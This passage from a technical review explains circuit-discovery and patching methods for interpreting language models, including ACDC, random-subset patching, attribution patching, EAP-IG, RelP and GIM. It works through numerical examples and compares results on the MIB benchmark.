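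Csordás and colleagues also tested whether deeper models perform the same computation in smaller steps. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model corresponded to one about halfway through the large model. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of calculation, the maps should have predicted the activations in those layers poorly.

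Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the earlier part of each model, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the stream, which suggests that they were erasing information. Later layers added vectors that pointed in the same direction as the stream and strengthened what was already there. This table gives the point where the change occurred in the instruction-tuned models, on grade-school maths problems:

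| Model size | Total layers | Layers up to the change | Share of total | Remaining layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 21 | 75% | 7 |
| 7B | 28 | 21 | 75% | 7 |
| 14B | 48 | 33 | 69% | 15 |
| 32B | 64 | 47 | 73% | 17 |

The share stayed roughly constant, so the deeper models had more layers of both types. At every size, skipping layers in the second half had less influence on later layers and on the output. The exact position of the change is less certain. Hu and colleagues also located it by converting the stream into token predictions at each layer. For one small model, the change appeared at 7% of the depth on one dataset and at 75% and 89% on two others. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

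Test scores can make the late layers look even less important. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and, without retraining, tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a layer after about the 18th usually had little effect on the score, and sometimes improved it. Larger models had more layers that could be removed without a significant loss. But a multiple-choice score changes only when the model picks a different option, so it can miss changes in the probabilities. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected MMLU but harmed maths performance.

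Sun and colleagues attribute the weak late layers to Pre-LN. To test this, they trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation took place. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first did little damage. In the Post-LN model, which normalised the stream after each addition, removing early layers did little damage and removing deep layers did more. This comparison is good evidence that the position of the weak layers depends on the design, although the models were small.

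Dividing the normalised input to each layer by the square root of the layer's number slowed the growth of the residual stream. Models with up to 7 billion parameters trained this way had lower losses, and their deeper layers contributed more. *DepthBench* (2026) compares ten ways of connecting layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Pre-LN models did not benefit from being deeper and narrower, even with modified normalisation or scaling, but some other designs did. The weak effects of late layers in today's models may therefore not carry over to models with different connections.

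### Compensation after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over the copying. McGrath and colleagues (2023) call such compensation the Hydra effect. When they ablated attention layers in a language model, a later attention layer often compensated. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading token, also reduced it less. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that could explain it because randomly switching off units during training favors networks that have substitutes.

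Suppose an attention layer adds 3.0 to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. If a researcher ablates the layer, later layers add 2.2 more than before, so the difference falls by only 0.8. If the researcher also holds the later layers at their original activations, the difference falls by the full 3.0. The 0.8 correctly measures the effect of removing the layer, but it understates how much the layer contributes in the intact model.

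Some compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from a substitute component. Suppose the final stream has length 10 and is the sum of two vectors at right angles, one component's output with length 6 and everything else with length 8 (6² + 8² = 10²). Ablating the component reduces the stream's length to 8. The final normalisation then restores the standard length, which makes everything else 25% larger than before. If the other components had added 2.0 to the logit difference, they now add 2.5.

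Compensation within a single run is different from recovery through further training. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the filters (groups of units that share weights) from one of two important layers in VGG-19, a large image classifier. One round of retraining brought accuracy back to within about a percentage point of its original level. Retraining changes the weights, so this recovery shows that the remaining filters could learn the task, not that they were already doing it.

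### Typical effects and largest effects

The baseline describes a typical component. If the effects of n components add up to a fixed total, their average is that total divided by n, so it falls as n grows. The largest effect does not have to fall. Suppose that one neuron contributes 5 to an output of 10 and the others share the remaining 5 equally. With 100 other neurons, each of them contributes 0.05, and with 1,000, each contributes 0.005, while the first neuron contributes 5 in both cases.

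Even without an exceptional neuron, the largest effect falls more slowly than the typical one as a layer widens. If contributions are independent and normally distributed, the typical effect in a layer of 100 neurons is 10% of the output's standard deviation, and the largest is about 27%. With 10,000 neurons, the typical effect is 1%, but the largest is about 4%.

Trained networks contain more extreme cases. Meyes and colleagues found two convolutional layers in VGG-19 where removing 10% of the filters did far more damage than in any other layer. The large turns in the first and last layers of the Pythia models also depart from the baseline.

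The most striking exception is a single weight in Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing it left the model unable to produce sensible text and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to about the level of guessing. The weight is in an early MLP block, where each output is a sum over about 11,000 neurons. The baseline for independent contributions predicts that removing one neuron would change that output by about 1%. But this weight helps to produce an exceptionally large activation, which persists in the residual stream and affects later layers. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did much less damage, so the weight's size does not explain its importance.

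Random sampling therefore works well for estimating the typical effect of a component but poorly for finding the largest. If one of the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 small were exceptional, a researcher who tested 1,000 at random would have less than a 3% chance of including it. Even when individual edges have weak effects, as in the deeper MNIST network that Venkatesh and colleagues studied, a few components elsewhere in the network may have strong ones. How unevenly the effects are spread also determines how much of a network someone can safely prune.

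## Measuring effects directly with fewer runs

If a few components account for most of the effect, researchers can find them without patching every component separately. One way is to delete unimportant edges during the search, so that whole parts of the network no longer need testing. Another is to patch many components at once and then work out which ones caused the change.

### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues developed, starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time. It compares the next-token probabilities of the full network, P, with those of the remaining circuit, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

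D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Start at the output and choose one of the edges that enter it.
3. Run the clean prompts, but give that edge its corrupted value. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values too.
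4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Test the node's other incoming edges, then move back through the network node by node until reaching the input.

The rule in step 4 is:

D(full ‖ circuit without the edge) − D(full ‖ circuit) < τ

Suppose that τ is 0.010 and earlier removals have raised the divergence to 0.050. If removing the next edge raises it to 0.056, the increase is 0.006, which is below τ, so the edge is left out. If removing the following edge would raise the divergence from 0.056 to 0.071, that edge is kept because the increase of 0.015 exceeds τ.

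Bayat Makou and colleagues print the rule without the subtraction, so it removes an edge only if the total divergence is below τ. Under that rule, both edges in the example would stay, and a circuit's divergence on the prompts used for the search could never reach the threshold. But their circuit for Pythia-70m has a divergence of 0.24, about 150 times its threshold of 0.00158, and for Pythia-410m the ratio is over 1,000. They measured these divergences on separate prompts, but the change of prompts could hardly explain such large gaps, so their software almost certainly included the subtraction.

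When τ limits the increase in divergence from each removal, removing n edges can raise the total divergence to almost nτ. The search removed about 890 edges from Pythia-70m, so the threshold would have allowed a divergence of up to 1.4. Because τ doesn't directly determine how faithful the final circuit is, researchers usually try several values. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 for each model and compared the sizes and divergences of the resulting circuits.

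Working backwards saves some tests, because a node that has lost all its outgoing edges cannot affect the output and its incoming edges don't need testing. For example, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has only two outgoing edges, one to the MLP block in its layer and one to the output. It has 432 incoming edges if queries, keys and values count separately, and ACDC can skip them all once both outgoing edges have been removed.

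One search by Conmy and colleagues on the task with the two names took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It treated each head's queries, keys and values as one destination and kept nine heads, all of which belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours, so the saving is smallest when the circuit is large. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed 736 GPU-hours to find their 75 circuits, an average of almost ten hours per circuit.

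The output measure also affects which edges remain. KL divergence can detect any change in the predictions, but logit difference treats an increase as an improvement. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference, they never recovered the heads that make the right name less likely, because removing those heads improves the score. They recovered them with KL divergence, but only at a very low threshold that also kept many heads outside the known circuit.

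### Why the order of tests matters

Each ACDC test depends on what the search has already removed. Conmy and colleagues show this with a small transformer in which two heads, a and b, both output 1, and an MLP block computes:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

In this example, heads a and b both output 1, and the result y is 1 if either head outputs 1. Setting a to zero leaves y at 1, so ACDC removes a. With a removed, setting b to zero changes y to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If it had tested b first, it would have kept a instead. ACDC therefore finds only one of the two heads, though testing each head separately in the intact network would have found neither.

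In most experiments, Conmy and colleagues tested edges from later layers first and, within a layer, those from higher-numbered heads first. For a two-layer model that copies repeated sequences, they got better results by reversing the order of the heads. No order of heads within a layer is right in general, because their numbering is arbitrary.

Small differences in the data can also change the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their searches on new samples of similarly common words. In Pythia-1.4b, on average, two circuits from these repeats shared only 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either. The researchers suggest that when several edges can do the same job, small differences determine which one ACDC keeps. Keeping only the edges found in most searches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but requires running the whole search several times.

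### Patching random subsets

Kramár and colleagues describe several ways to patch many nodes in one run. These methods rely on an additivity assumption, that the effect of patching a set of nodes is approximately the sum of the effects of patching each node separately.

In the subset method, each run includes every node independently with a small probability p. The researcher patches all the chosen nodes together and records the effect. After many runs, the estimate for a node is:

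estimated effect = mean effect of sets with the node − mean effect of sets without it

Suppose a network has three nodes with effects of +5 (A), −5 (B) and +1 (C), and p is ½, so that all eight possible sets are equally likely. This table shows the effect of each set:

| Other nodes in the set | Without A | With A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| B | −5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 6 |
| B and C | −4 | 1 |
| Mean | −2 | 3 |

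The difference between the means is 5, which is A's true effect. B and C appear equally often in both columns, so their effects cancel out.

With more nodes, researchers can test only a sample of the possible sets, and the other nodes add noise. Suppose there are N nodes with a typical (root-mean-square) effect of s, and the researcher makes M runs. The variance of the other nodes' total contribution to a run is about Np(1 − p)s². A given node appears in about pM sets and is absent from about (1 − p)M, so the variance of its estimate is:

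Np(1 − p)s² × [1/(pM) + 1/((1 − p)M)] = Ns²/M

The standard error is therefore s√(N/M). With 1,000 runs on the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small, it is about 6 times the typical effect. An ordinary neuron's effect would be indistinguishable from noise, but a neuron with 40 times the typical effect would stand out. Testing 1,000 neurons one at a time would probably miss that neuron. The subset method is therefore good at finding exceptional nodes, but it needs many more runs to measure ordinary ones.

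If effects are exactly additive, p does not affect the standard error, but it matters when nodes interact. Kramár and colleagues show that if the interactions are between pairs of nodes, the estimate is wrong by p times the sum of the node's interactions with all the others. If that sum is −5, the error is −0.15 with p = 0.03 and −2.5 with p = 0.5. They used p = 0.01 and p = 0.03 in their experiments, after finding that larger values consistently did worse.

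Each run can also use a different prompt pair, so the method averages over a dataset without repeating the search for every pair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it over their other group methods when there are many prompts.

### Fixed blocks and hierarchies

The researcher can also divide the nodes at random into fixed blocks, patch each block once, and then test nodes individually, starting with those in the highest-scoring block and moving on to the next. Smaller blocks require more runs in the first stage but fewer in the second. If only one of N nodes matters, finding it with blocks of size b takes up to N/b + b runs, which is lowest when b = √N. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, this gives 192 blocks of 192 neurons and at most 384 runs.

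Opposite effects within a block can cancel and hide important nodes. If A and B from the example above share a block, their effects of +5 and −5 add up to 0. A block in which only C has an effect scores 1, so the search opens it first, although A and B each have five times C's effect. In the subset method, A and B appear with different nodes in each run, so their effects don't keep canceling.

A hierarchy applies the same idea repeatedly. The researcher divides the nodes into a few large blocks, patches each one, divides the block with the largest effect into smaller blocks and continues until a single node remains. With B blocks at each level, N nodes require about log_B N levels, so the cost of finding one dominant node is about:

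B × log_B N

Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. Dividing by 10 at each level takes 10 levels and 100 runs, while dividing by 3 takes 20 levels but only 60 runs. In general, dividing N nodes by B at each level takes about B log_B N runs. Since log_B N = ln N / ln B, the number of runs is roughly proportional to B / ln B, which is lowest when B is about 2.72. The best whole number is therefore 3, which Kramár and colleagues used in their experiments.

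These figures assume that every other node has an effect of zero. Each of the ten top-level blocks contains 270 million nodes. If their effects were independent, additive and as likely to be negative as positive, their sum would typically be about √270,000,000, or 16,000, times the typical effect of one node. An important node would need an effect at least roughly as large as that sum to stand out. Starting with smaller blocks reduces this noise but requires more runs. Blocks of 531,441 nodes (3¹²) would reduce it to about 730 times a typical effect, but the top level alone would take about 5,100 runs.

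In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, these group methods found important nodes with fewer runs than testing nodes in random order. Ranking nodes by a gradient-based estimate took even fewer runs. Kramár and colleagues suggest that group methods may be more useful for large components such as whole layers, where gradients may be less accurate.

### Sparse recovery

The subset method estimates each node's effect separately and treats the other nodes as noise. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead estimate all the effects together using compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero.

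Bair and colleagues zero-ablated random sets of attention heads and measured the model's accuracy on a task. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the ablated heads + noise

When there are fewer measurements than heads, many combinations of effects fit the data equally well. To choose among them, Bair and colleagues used Lasso regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the effects. This penalty sets most estimates to zero. In theory, if k of N heads matter and their effects are additive, the number of measurements needed grows as k × log(N/k). For 5 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, this expression is about 27, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theory doesn't specify.

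The researchers compared four ways of choosing five heads. For each, they ablated the chosen heads and measured how far accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. An evaluation here means running the model on 100 problems.

| Method | Evaluations | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most important head, then test all the others again | 5,120 | 55.4 |
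| Test every head once | 1,024 | 47.9 |
| Lasso with random sets | 200 | 39.5 |
| Lasso with sets that include each head about equally often | 100 | 48.4 |

The last result was better than the method's average across three random seeds, which was 40.6 points with a standard deviation of 6.8. Ablating the heads the method selected lowered average scores on four general benchmarks by only about 1 point, so the damage was largely specific to maths.

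The method was less reliable at identifying individual heads. With 100 evaluations, it found on average a third of the five heads that were most important in separate tests, and with 300 it found about half. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads accounted for a fall of 35 points, while the others mattered less and were harder to rank. On a rhyming task, intervening on the heads that Lasso selected with 100 evaluations reduced accuracy by 34.5 points, compared with 59.3 points for the heads selected by repeated testing. The method can therefore find a few dominant heads with a small number of evaluations, but it doesn't reliably rank the rest.

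### When effects do not add up

Backup heads break the additivity assumption. On the two-name task, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the heads that normally copy the right name and 0.74 for their backups. The backups had reversed the ranking by compensating for the main heads. With randomly chosen later heads also held at their original activations, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

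Testing every combination of heads would be impossible, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets to test. It gives each head a score that determines its chance of entering a set. At each step, it draws several sets of the same size, patches each one and adjusts the scores to favor sets with large effects. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup are likely to appear together, and shrink during training to separate the important heads from the rest.

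The number of runs depends on the length of training rather than the number of heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, training took two to eight times as long as separate patching.

JuntaLearner's main benefit on large models is speed, since its rankings were only slightly better than those from separate patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the top-ranked heads and measured the share of performance lost, averaging over circuits of different sizes and giving small ones more weight. JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with its standard settings, and separate patching scored 0.64. Holding all eligible later heads at their original activations made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama, even though this kind of intervention had corrected the ranking of the backups.

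### Verifying the top candidates

Researchers can also rank all the nodes using an estimate that takes little compute, then measure the top candidates directly by patching them one at a time. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. A false positive wastes only one run, because patching the node reveals its true effect. A false negative is more serious, since a node with a large effect may rank too low to ever be tested.

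To compare rankings, Kramár and colleagues measure the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to make the estimates and then verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. Suppose the estimates take the equivalent of 3 passes, and they rank nine of the ten most important nodes among the first 40 and the tenth at number 5,000. Checking nodes in ranked order then takes 5,003 passes to verify all ten, but 43 to verify nine. With a perfect ranking that took no passes to produce, verifying all ten would take 10.

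This is why Kramár and colleagues report the compute needed to find both 90% and all of the important nodes. In Pythia-12B, results for the 90% target showed that their best gradient-based score, AtP*, gave false negatives for only a small minority of nodes. But calculating the compute needed requires knowing every node's true effect. A researcher working on a new problem doesn't have this information, and so can't tell whether the next important node is ranked 41st or 5,000th.

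### Bounding the largest missed effect

Random subsets can help researchers decide when to stop. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 nodes with the highest AtP* scores and looked for an upper limit on the effects of the rest:

1. Patch random subsets of the remaining nodes.
2. For each node, calculate the difference between the mean effect of sets with it and sets without it, along with the standard error of that difference.
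3. Choose a possible limit θ and test the hypothesis that the node's true effect is at least θ in size.
4. Find the smallest θ that the data rule out for every remaining node at the chosen confidence level.

The test statistic is:

t = (θ − |difference|) / standard error

A large t means that an effect as big as θ is unlikely. For example, suppose p is 0.03, the researcher patches 10,000 subsets, and their effects have a standard deviation of 1. Each node appears in about 300 subsets, so the standard error is about 0.059. If the measured difference is 0.05, the test rules out effects above 0.19 with 99% confidence. With 40,000 subsets and the same difference, the limit falls to 0.12. The node with the highest limit determines the result for the whole network.

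Testing many nodes usually requires a correction for false alarms, but this procedure doesn't need one. If some node has an effect of θ or more, the procedure can wrongly conclude that none does only if the test rules out that node, which happens at most 1% of the time at 99% confidence.

Kramár and colleagues checked the limits against known effects. In one case, AtP* had missed a node with a large effect, and the procedure found it fairly early. In another, which used many prompt pairs, AtP* had missed no large effect, and the limit kept falling as they added runs. The second check took far fewer runs than patching 1,024 nodes on every prompt pair, which would take 122,880 runs for 120 pairs.

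The limit depends on the same assumptions as the subset estimates, including that the effects are approximately normally distributed and interactions are small. It also applies to average effects. Kramár and colleagues found a few nodes that responded to only one name. In their version of the two-name task, each of the six names is the right answer in 20 of the 120 prompt pairs. A node with an effect of 3.0 on one name's 20 pairs and none on the others has an average effect of only 0.5, so it could fall below the limit despite being important for that name.

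## Estimating node and edge importance from gradients

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the separate patched runs with estimates based on gradients. The gradient of an output measure with respect to an activation is how fast the measure changes as the activation changes slightly. Multiplying this rate by the change that patching would make to the activation estimates the patch's effect on the measure.

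### The first-order estimate

Let m(a) be the output measure when a component has activation a, and let a′ be the component's activation on the corrupted prompt. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives:

m(a′) = m(a) + (a′ − a) m′(a) + ½(a′ − a)² m″(a) + …

The effect of the patch is m(a′) − m(a). Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

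If the activation is a vector, the product is a dot product. The calculation takes three passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save a′ for every component.
2. Run the clean prompt and save a for every component.
3. Run a backward pass from the output measure, which applies the chain rule layer by layer and gives the gradient for every component.

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so scoring every node takes about as much compute as four forward passes, regardless of the number of nodes.

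In the three-neuron network from the first section, the output is 3A + 1 when A is positive, so its gradient with respect to A is 3. Changing A from 3 to 5 therefore has an estimated effect of 2 × 3 = 6, which exactly matches the effect measured earlier because the network is linear over that range. In general, the error is the sum of the terms left out of the expansion, which grow with the size of the change and the curvature of the function.

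When there are many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Otherwise, a node that raises the measure on some prompts and lowers it on others could get a score near zero.

### Scoring edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same formula to a single connection. For an edge from component u to component v, Hanna and colleagues write the score as:

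(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u. Suppose that u's output has only two numbers, (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (0, 4) on the corrupted one, so the difference is (−1, 2). It feeds an MLP block, where the gradient is (0.5, −0.25), and a later head, where the gradient is (0.2, 0.3). The scores are:

- edge to the MLP block: −1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.25) = −1.0
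- edge to the head: −1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = +0.4

If u has no other outgoing edges, its node score is −0.6, the sum of the two edge scores. First-order estimates always add up this way, even in deep networks where the true effects don't.

EAP needs only one difference for each source and one gradient for each destination. For GPT-2 small, 157 differences and 445 gradients produce all 32,491 edge scores. The dot products add noticeable computation in large models. For CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges and a hidden dimension of 5,120, they require about 20 billion multiplications per token, compared with about 13 billion for a forward pass.

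*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP and compared it with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on the third. EAP can rank edges usefully even when it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. On a task where a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects on average.

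### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate can be close to zero for a large effect if the function is flat at the clean activation but not at the corrupted one. Attention often behaves this way. A head gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by a, the first token's weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

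Suppose the head adds 4w to the logit difference, and an edge into the head's key input affects a. On the clean prompt a is 6, so w is 0.998. Patching the edge lowers a to −2 and w to 0.119, and the true effect is 4 × (0.119 − 0.998) = −3.51. But the gradient of w at a = 6 is only w(1 − w) = 0.0025, so the estimate is:

(−2 − 6) × 4 × 0.0025 = −0.08

An edge with one of the largest effects in the network could therefore rank near the bottom.

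Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the example, this gives the correct answer of −3.51, because the output depends linearly on w. Recalculating the weights for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Gradient estimates of a node's total effect can have large relative errors when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a node raises the output measure by 2.00 directly and lowers it by 1.80 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.20. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.00 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

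GradDrop reduces this risk by calculating the scores once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values. Suppose the network has five layers, the node is in layer 1 and its indirect effect passes only through layer 3. Blocking layer 3 removes the indirect part and leaves an estimate of 2.00. Blocking layer 1 gives 0 because it blocks the node itself, and blocking the other three layers gives 0.02 each. GradDrop adds these estimates and divides by L − 1 (here 4), where L is the number of layers, for a score of 0.52. That is too high, but it makes the node more likely to be verified than a score of 0.02 would.

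The correction weakens with depth if only one layer carries the indirect effect. With 36 layers, the same calculation gives 0.08. GradDrop also needs L extra backward passes, or (L + 1)/2 if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

AtP* combines the two corrections. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They treated individual MLP neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads as nodes, with separate nodes for each token position. They used one prompt pair about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, one from the two-name task, and one made up of unrelated passages. They also used two larger sets of prompts, including the 120 two-name pairs.

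Plain attribution patching needed less computation than the group methods, and AtP* did better still. AtP* was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts. On the cities prompt in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from recalculating the softmax.

GradDrop's benefits were narrower. In the same model, it corrected the rankings of three neurons that plain attribution patching had placed far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain its low ranking. GradDrop helped less when averaging over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tended to occur only on particular prompts.

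### Integrated gradients

A more general solution is to measure the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs and take the average. Hanna and colleagues call their version EAP-IG, after the older method of integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in N steps and replaces the single gradient in the EAP formula with:

(1/N) Σ ∂m/∂(input of v), evaluated at blend k/N for k = 1, …, N

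In the attention example, suppose that a rises evenly from −2 to 6 as the blend moves from the corrupted to the clean prompt. With five steps, the gradients of w are 0.240, 0.178, 0.054, 0.012 and 0.002, which average 0.097. The estimate becomes −8 × 4 × 0.097, or about −3.1, which is much closer to the true effect of −3.51, even though the method doesn't treat attention specially.

EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the output measure. On the clean prompt, the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and plain EAP would score every edge zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients at the blended inputs, which are generally not zero.

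On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits chosen from exact patching effects were sometimes better than both. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so EAP-IG should in theory take about five times as long as EAP. Another version blends the activations of each layer in turn instead of the token embeddings, so the compute it needs also grows with depth.

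### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the backward pass instead of repeating it. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In a transformer, this mostly means treating part of each non-linear operation as a constant:

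- In normalisation, the number that divides the activations stays constant.
- In attention, the weights stay constant.
- In activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the second factor stays constant.
- Where two signals multiply each other, each receives half the credit.

SiLU shows why this can help. Its minimum value is about −0.28, at x = −1.28, where its gradient is zero. Changing x from there to 0 raises the output by 0.28, but attribution patching predicts no change. RelP uses the constant factor of 0.218 and correctly predicts 1.28 × 0.218 = 0.28. However, RelP is exact only for a change to zero. If x changes to 1 instead, the true effect is 1.01, but RelP predicts 0.50.

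Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it would give a score of exactly zero to the edge in the earlier attention example, which affects the output only by changing those weights. RelP can therefore miss components that determine where a head attends, even if it accurately estimates the effects of the information the head copies.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with the true effects of patching on 100 two-name prompt pairs in eight models. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Kramár and colleagues had tested much smaller components, where a patch makes a smaller change.

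RelP also works on individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used it to find the MLP neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do the same, although it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

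This table compares the costs, counting a backward pass as two forward passes and using five steps for integrated gradients:

| Method | Passes for each prompt pair | Cost for 80 layers, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, EAP or RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| Attribution patching with recalculated softmax | Up to 2 more forward | Under 6 |
| AtP* | L more backward, or (L + 1)/2 with reuse | About 165, or 85 with reuse |
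| EAP-IG with blended inputs | N forward and backward, 1 more forward | 16 |
| Integrated gradients with blended activations | N × L forward and backward | About 1,200 |

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared several of these methods in MIB, using four models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were the two-name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and measured faithfulness using logit differences.

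They summarise the results in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes. It can exceed 1, since a circuit may outperform the full model if it leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. These are the CMD scores on the two-name task:

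| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG with blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG with blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run | Not run |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average results on both measures, but it was not best in every case. On the harder science questions, for example, plain EAP did better, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.22 for EAP-IG.

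Exact patching did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, as it was so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, so it can miss joint effects.

Other researchers have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB.

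### Components that interact

Even a perfect estimate of each component's separate effect would miss components that matter only in combination. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens inside a single attention head.

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens moves all the weight to the other, so the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third token and changes the output to 0.

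The gradient has the same problem. If wⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the output's gradient with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to token j's score is:

wⱼ × Σ wₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other tokens k

When the tokens with large weights carry the same information, their values of g are equal and the gradient is close to zero. The estimate is accurate for a single patch, which has almost no effect, but it misses the joint effect of patching several tokens. Under saturation, the estimate is wrong for a single patch too. Edin and colleagues call this problem with equal values attention self-repair. They found it in every input they tested, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

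Gradient estimates can also count an effect twice. Suppose an attention head multiplies a query of 4x by a key of 5x. When x is 3, the product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting x to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient is 40x = 120, so the first-order estimate of the drop is 3 × 120 = 360.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the attention weights before calculating their gradients, so that tokens with different information affect the result. It also holds the normalisation factor constant and halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply each other. The last two changes resemble RelP's rules, but GIM still passes gradients through the attention weights.

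On MIB, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, GIM and EAP-IG performed about equally. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. This would make it more useful for finding components that support a behaviour, but not necessarily for reproducing everything the model does. Their comparison doesn't include RelP, so it can't show whether GIM or RelP is better.

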